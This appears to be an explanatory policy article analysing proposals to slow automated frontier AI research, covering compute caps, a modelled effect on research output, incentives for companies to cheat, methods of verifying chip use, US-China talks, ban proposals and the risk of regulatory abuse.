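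Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to make AI safe, so they want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting. A percentage cap also weakens as companies buy chips. If a company's computing doubled every year, then after about two years 15% of it would equal the amount the company used for capabilities research before the cap, when that research took 64% of the total.

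### What halving AI research labour would do

Cotra, of METR, estimated Anthropic's speed-up with a model in which research output depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments. The same model gives a rough idea of what cutting automated research would do. If AI does all the research labour, halving that labour while leaving computing for experiments unchanged would reduce output by about 29%, because output scales with the square root of labour. Work that would have taken a year would take about 17 months.

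The result depends heavily on where the freed chips go. Suppose the company had been using equal numbers of chips for AI researchers and for experiments:

| Change | Research output | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Halve AI labour and give the freed chips to customers or safety work | 0.71 | 29% |
| Halve AI labour and use the freed chips for more experiments | 0.87 | 13% |
| Halve both AI labour and experiments | 0.50 | 50% |

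A rule that restricts only research agents would therefore lose more than half its effect if the company could use the agents' chips for experiments instead. OpenAI's researchers offset most of the Astra restriction in a similar way. A cap on all capabilities research avoids this problem. In the model, cutting that research from 64% to 15% of computing would reduce output by 77%.

The calculation ignores that people still do some of the research and that a company would presumably shut down its least useful agents first, so halving AI labour might reduce research output by less than 29%. It also ignores what limits the number of experiments. If experiments were already waiting for chips, having fewer agents might make hardly any difference, but if each experiment needed an agent to run it, halving the agents could halve the output.

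The loss can compound over time, because slower research produces weaker AI researchers for the next round. But the company also uses up its easy ideas more slowly, and serving more customers brings in money for more chips. Overall progress would fall by less than research output, because larger training runs also contribute to it. If software accounts for two thirds of progress and training runs keep growing as before, a 29% cut in software research would slow overall progress by about 19%.

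The model also leaves out the benefits of using the freed chips elsewhere, which are the main reason for moving them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. The company can take extra computing for safety from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Which option harms customers less depends on how much they would gain from the finished technology.

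In Gan's baseline, a company that moves computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. If the company also cuts capabilities research, with the same limit on what customers lose, either result improves by no more than one percentage point. This is a problem for proposals that would give customers most of the chips freed from capabilities research, because it suggests that giving more chips to safety research matters more than slowing capabilities research. But Gan has to assume how much a given amount of computing improves safety, and nobody has measured that. If safety researchers mainly need time to think or to test models in use, slowing capabilities research could matter much more.

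### The incentive to cheat

Even companies that want to slow down may not do so if they expect their rivals to continue. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented payoffs for two companies, A and B, with A's payoff first in each pair:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 for slowing down and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets nothing for slowing down and 1 for racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

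Inspection can change this. Suppose A promises to slow down but secretly races, and B catches it with probability q. B then races too, leaving both with 1. A's expected payoff from cheating is

$$4(1-q)+1q = 4-3q$$

Cheating is worse than keeping the promise when this is less than 3, meaning q is above one third. So an agreement could work even if inspectors missed half the cheating. But if getting ahead were worth 10 instead of 4, B would need to catch more than 78% of attempts. Automated research may make getting ahead more valuable, because a small lead could grow quickly.

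Companies' beliefs about the danger also matter. If A thought that racing alone carried a serious risk of disaster, its payoff from doing so might be 2, and A would prefer to slow down as long as B did. Better evidence of the risks would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, but checks would still be needed because A would have to trust B to slow down.

Companies could begin without waiting for governments. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Competition law is one obstacle, because it usually forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, said antitrust makes a slowdown harder to coordinate. Regulators could reduce the problem by stating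 in advance which safety agreements they would allow.

### Checking how others use their chips

Within one country, courts and auditors can enforce an agreement without new technology. Between countries, each side needs a way to check the other without learning its secrets. IFP describes four methods:

- Meters in a data centre record signals such as power use, which can reveal what kind of work the chips are doing.
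- Secure mechanisms built into the chips confirm particular facts about their use.
- Inspectors' systems rerun a small sample of the work to check that it matches what the owner declared, without giving inspectors the sensitive data.
- A trusted AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of these is ready. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification. The AI inspector would also require each country to trust a model that someone else might have trained or tampered with.

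Audits of companies' own records are closer to being usable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in a longer online version of their proposal, accept that a determined cheat could get past basic checks, but think stronger ones could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's computing, a company with a 15% cap could secretly use 21%, or 40% more than its limit. That is a large excess, but still much less than the company could use with no limit.

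Almost every design needs some check of this kind. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that a company can break nearly any restriction on research by using chips that nobody monitors. This applies even to rules that don't mention computing, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally.

Inspectors also can't check data centres they don't know about, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites using satellites, chip supply records and other sources, much as they help track nuclear material. It proposes a government and industry consortium to build prototypes, with a contest in which teams using real chips win prizes for breaking mock agreements without being caught. The contest is a good way to find weaknesses before a hostile government does.

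IFP fears that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing if verification doesn't improve, because governments can more easily tell whether a data centre is switched off than what it is computing.

### Talks between the US and China

In September 2026, Axios reported that the US and Chinese governments would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control".

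Neither statement limits the pace of anyone's research. IFP wants the US to use the talks to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Sharing incident reports is a more realistic first step, because a government can benefit from a warning about a dangerous behaviour without verifying how many chips the other side has. Over time, the reports could also help both governments agree on what the risks are.

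### The case for a ban

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

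Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, criticises the July letter on similar grounds. He compares AI to a bridge that a city would close at once because many engineers expect it to collapse. He also doubts that security measures or oversight would help much once AI systems were improving themselves. If he is right, moving half of a company's chips to safety research would delay a disaster but not prevent it.

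IFP replies that broad bans would give up too much. For example, the ban on data centres that some politicians have proposed would slow AI research but also remove computing that could help solve other problems. Leicht adds that stopping progress and then resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder. If the title of Reason's article is accurate, the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid models that people already use.

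A ban is simpler to verify than a limit on particular kinds of research, and it doesn't rely on regulators spotting the right moment to act. But a ban in one country, like a slowdown in one country, would still let developers elsewhere continue. Casar's narrower idea and IFP's would both restrict the riskiest automated research and leave most uses of AI alone, but Casar would act now, while IFP would wait for a threshold.

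### Lost benefits and the race with China

Other critics worry about any slowdown, because if AI could bring forward a cure by five years, delaying the research by a year would lead to more deaths. IFP accepts that nobody should take such a decision lightly, but argues that moving chips to customers and applications would deliver some benefits sooner, and that a serious accident could lead to much harsher restrictions. This reply is fairly convincing for benefits that existing models can provide, but less so for those that need a more capable model.

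The fear of losing to China is harder to answer. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI does more of the work of researchers and other workers, the amount of work a country can do depends increasingly on its computing power, so the US could slow down and still stay ahead.

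The ratio is less reassuring if the US total is divided among competitors, an objection Parrack also considers. Suppose China has one unit of computing and five US companies share nine units equally. With a 15% cap, each US company could use 0.27 units for capabilities research. If China pooled its chips and used 64% of them for the same purpose, it would have 0.64 units, more than twice as much as any one US company. The five US companies would still have 1.35 units in total, but they would have to share their results to benefit from the combined amount, and competition law and commercial rivalry both discourage sharing.

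A US slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much they rely on copying, which outsiders can't measure. The US could limit the risk of losing its lead by slowing down in small steps and ending the slowdown if China's best models caught up faster than expected. Better security and controls on chip exports, both of which IFP recommends, would also make a slowdown safer.

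### Who would control the brakes

Any authority that can slow a company's research can use that power to favour a competitor. The leading companies might support a limit because it protects their position, and critics can reasonably point out that OpenAI helped word the letter calling for one. A government could also threaten to classify a company's work as dangerous unless the company cooperated on something unrelated. This worry is plausible because the US government has already shut down two Anthropic models with little public explanation.

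Some signatories share this concern. An OpenAI employee who uses the name viemccoy signed the letter but promised to resist a permanent pause and a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". IFP's fifth criterion addresses the same danger, but IFP doesn't explain how to keep a future administration from ignoring the criterion.

The design of the limit would affect who gains. A limit on pretraining loss holds back the leader while others catch up, so it is a poor way to protect the company in front. A cap on the share of chips used for research would hurt new companies most, even though it applies equally to everyone. A start-up with few customers has little use for the chips it would have to move out of research, while OpenAI could use them to serve its paying customers. Exempting companies below a certain amount of computing would help, as long as regulators stopped larger companies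 from splitting themselves up to qualify.

Congress could also make the power harder to abuse by publishing the thresholds in advance, letting companies appeal quickly to a court, and making each restriction expire unless officials justify renewing it. Expiry dates carry some risk, because a company that knows when a limit will end can save up its discoveries for that day. Officials could instead lift the limit in stages, checking at each stage that safety work has kept up.
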